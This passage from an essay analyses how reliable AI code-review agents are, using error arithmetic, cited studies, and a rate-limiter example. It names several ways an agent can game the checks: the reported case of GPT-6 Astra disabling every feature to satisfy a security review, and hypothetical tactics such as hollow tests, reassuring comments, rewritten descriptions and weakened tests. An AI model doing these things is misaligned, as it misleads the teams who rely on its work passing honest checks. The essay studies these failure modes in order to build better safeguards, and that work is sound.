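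A team could add a second agent with the same rates and require both to pass a change. If the second agent's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it misses 30% of the remaining 150 defects, or 45, and passes 90% of the remaining sound changes, or 7,695. The share of defects falls to about 0.6%. But if the second agent always agrees with the first, it catches nothing new, and the share stays at 1.7% even though the team pays for two reviews and sees two good scores.

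The results of *Code Review Agent Benchmark* give a rough idea of where real tools fall between these extremes. Claude Code missed 67.9% of the issues. Adding the other three tools raised the total found by 9.4 percentage points, so together they found about 14% of what Claude Code had missed. If their misses had been unrelated to Claude Code's and to each other's, they would have found about 54%. The last row of the table applies the 14% to the invented example.

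| Reviewers | Defective changes that pass | Sound changes that pass | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5.00% |
| One agent | 150 | 8,550 | 1.72% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 45 | 7,695 | 0.58% |
| Two that always agree | 150 | 8,550 | 1.72% |
| Two, where the second finds 14% of the first one's misses | 129 | 7,695 | 1.65% |

In the last row, the second agent stops 21 more defective changes and 855 more sound ones. That's a poor trade, although it would be better if both agents tended to raise false alarms about the same changes. The agents miss some of the same defects partly because some issues are hard for any outsider to spot, but a defect they both miss still reaches customers.

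Some developers use a second company's model to get a more independent opinion. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, recommends this along with no longer reading diffs. Using a second company's model is sensible, but the gain may be small. Yang and colleagues combined reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Compared with one of the OpenAI models alone, this found 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 3.8 points more of the others. Combining three reviews from that same OpenAI model did slightly better, with gains of 2.4 and 4.6 points. An agent combined each set of three lists and may have thrown out correct findings, so the experiment probably understates how many bugs the reviews found between them.

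Yang and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition in the code was wrong, but a comment beside it and the author's description both stated the intended behavior. Every model endorsed the faulty condition. In another case, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

This is worrying for Trails, because Claude Code or Codex may have written the code, the comment and the description that either agent then reviews. The catch rates above don't cover this case well, because Yang and colleagues used changes made between 2015 and 2026, most of which presumably had human authors. An agent might do worse at reviewing code from its own model if it is prone to the same wrong assumptions when reviewing as when writing.

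Models may also favor work from their own model family. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by having models from three companies judge whether a finding matched the known bug. The three judges almost always agreed, so the bias probably had little effect on that task, where each judge could compare the finding with a description of the bug. It could matter more for a score like Slop, which is largely a matter of taste, because a Claude agent would judge Claude's code by a standard that the code was likely to meet.

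When an AI reviewer finds no problems in AI-written code, it is hard to tell whether the code is good or both AIs missed the same bugs. In *Bring Receipts*, Grebenyuk (2026) has his coding agent review its own bug fixes before it opens a pull request. Before he added this step, the repository's AI reviewer had flagged 10 of 23 such pull requests. Afterwards it flagged 1 of 11, and only for something trivial. The early review may remove the bugs, or it may remove only the kind that AI reviewers notice. Eleven pull requests are too few to tell, and no number of further AI reviews would settle the question. Grebenyuk trusts evidence he can check, such as screenshots from before and after a fix, rather than either review.

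### Looping until the scores are green

Having agents loop until the scores are green is meant to improve the code, with a review agent finding problems such as the made-up address and the coding agent fixing them. But an agent working toward a score can also find ways to raise it without improving the code. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

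In late October, Willison shared an example from Jacob, a game developer whose team gives its agents a lot of freedom. The team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems from a security review. It switched off every feature in the product and left a note to turn them back on after the security work. A disabled feature is secure in a sense, so a review agent that scored only security might well have rated the change highly.

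Each score on Entire's home page has a shortcut of this kind:

- **Test coverage** goes up if the agent adds tests that run the rate limiter and never check whether it refuses the 101st request.
- **Risk** might go down if the agent adds a confident comment about why the code is safe. The Selenium case suggests that reviewers can believe such comments.
- **Intent drift** goes down if the agent rewrites the trail's description to match what it built, assuming the team lets it edit the description.

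An agent can also make a failing check pass by weakening a test. Suppose the test sends 101 requests and expects a refusal, but the agent's code lets 110 through. Changing the test to send 200 requests makes it pass. A reader who saw that line in the diff would probably ask about it, which is a reason to read changes to existing tests even when nobody reads the rest of the diff.

Repeated attempts cause trouble even if the agent isn't exploiting anything. Go back to the invented agent that misses 30% of defective changes, and suppose its misses are random, so that it might catch a defect on one run and overlook it on the next. If the coding agent pushes three times without really fixing the defect, the chance that at least one run passes is

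1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

After five pushes, the chance that an unfixed defect has received at least one good score is 83%. A loop that stops at the first good score will therefore let through most of the defects that the coding agent fails to fix. Trails offers some protection because a finding stays open until someone resolves or dismisses it, whereas each new score replaces the old one. It also helps that Trails displays the five previous runs. A score that turned green after a push that only changed comments deserves a closer look.

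If the misses aren't random, the agent overlooks the same defect in every review. The score is green from the first run, and rerunning the review doesn't change it.

### Whether the other checks are separate

Trails does not require anyone to trust a score. Findings, CI, a team's own review agents and human approvals are all separate from the score, and a defect would have to get past all of them. But these checks depend on each other more than they appear to on the page.

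The same review agents produce both the findings and the scores. An agent that misses the made-up address will report no finding and also give a good Security score, so the two agree even when the agent is wrong.

A team's own review agents are useful because they can check for things a general reviewer might skip, such as a rate limit on every new endpoint. Yang and colleagues recommend instructions like this for things that agents neglect by default, such as usability and compatibility with older versions. But a custom agent runs on the same products, so it is likely to share their weaknesses on hard questions. In the same study, prompting for more comprehensive findings improved most models' results by about five points but hardly helped Opus 5.

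CI is more independent than an AI reviewer because it runs the code. The review agents in the study mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran anything. If the team's existing tests are good and the coding agent can't change them, CI results can show that a review agent was wrong to accept a false comment. In Jacob's game, tests that used the features would have failed when GPT-6 Astra switched those features off. CI is no longer independent if the coding agent is allowed to edit or skip the tests.

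Human approval is potentially the most independent check, because a person can know things that appear nowhere in the repository, but its independence depends on what the person looks at. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places, so they found more minor issues, but they didn't find more high-severity ones or save time. An approver who starts with the scores and findings will tend to look where the agents looked, and if he looks only there, his approval mostly repeats theirs.

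So the reply is strongest for a team with its own trusted tests and an approver who forms an opinion before looking at the scores. It's weakest for a new project in which agents write the code, the tests and the reviews, and such projects may be the most likely to try a new hosting platform.

### A defect that no agent notices

The Human Review Required score is supposed to cover the remaining cases by indicating when a person should review the code, but it can't reliably do this for defects that the agents don't see.

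Suppose the rate limiter keeps its count in the memory of the server that handles the request. The code is tidy, the limit is 100 requests a minute as the product manager asked, and the tests pass. But the company runs the API on ten servers, and each one keeps its own count, so a customer whose requests are spread evenly can send 1,000 a minute. The number of servers is in a settings file in another repository. No review agent opens that file, and CI uses a single server, so there are no findings and every score is good.

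If an agent bases its Human Review Required score on the problems it has found, a change whose problems it missed will get a low score. The team would then skip reading a change that needed human review. A score produced this way adds nothing to the findings, which already cover whatever the agent noticed.

The score could work if it depended on the kind of change rather than its apparent quality. This change affects every customer, keeps its own record of requests and adds more than a thousand lines, so a cautious rule would send it to a person even if nobody suspected the bug. The rule could also cover the changes on which Yang and colleagues found that agents miss the most: large ones, ones that mix code with tests and settings, and bug fixes, where the agent may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook new damage. A program could check most of these conditions without AI, which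 would also make the rule harder for a coding agent to evade through persuasion.

Such a rule should also account for the damage a faulty change could do. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on what happens if it breaks. Even Bronsdon, who tells developers to stop reading code, makes an exception for critical systems. A team could skip reading the code for a rate limiter on an internal dashboard, but probably shouldn't if the limiter protects a public API.

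A human reviewer who doesn't know about the ten servers will also miss the bug, even after reading all 1,230 lines, while one who does know might spot it from a one-sentence description of the design. A team lead at Linear, which makes project-planning software, reviews changes in roughly this way. According to Foma, he has stopped reading diffs line by line and spends the time on whether a change fits the system and solves the right problem. That would be a good use of a reviewer's time on this change too.

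A team can cut back on reading gradually and watch the results. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how that team at Anthropic looks for the smallest amount of human review time that doesn't raise the number of reverts or incidents. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that agents do well, since it sells both a coding agent and a review product, but the method is reasonable and other teams can copy it. However, the method misses bugs that surface slowly. The one in the rate limiter would stay hidden until a customer sent enough requests to bring down the API.

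For slower bugs, the team could test Human Review Required directly. It could run Trails on old changes later found to contain bugs and count how often Trails marked them as needing human review. For new changes, it could pick trails at random from those marked as not needing review and have someone read them carefully. If the reader finds no serious defect in 100 trails, the true share with serious defects is probably below 3%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. To show that the share is below 1%, the team would have to read 300 without finding one. These figures include only defects that a careful reader can find.
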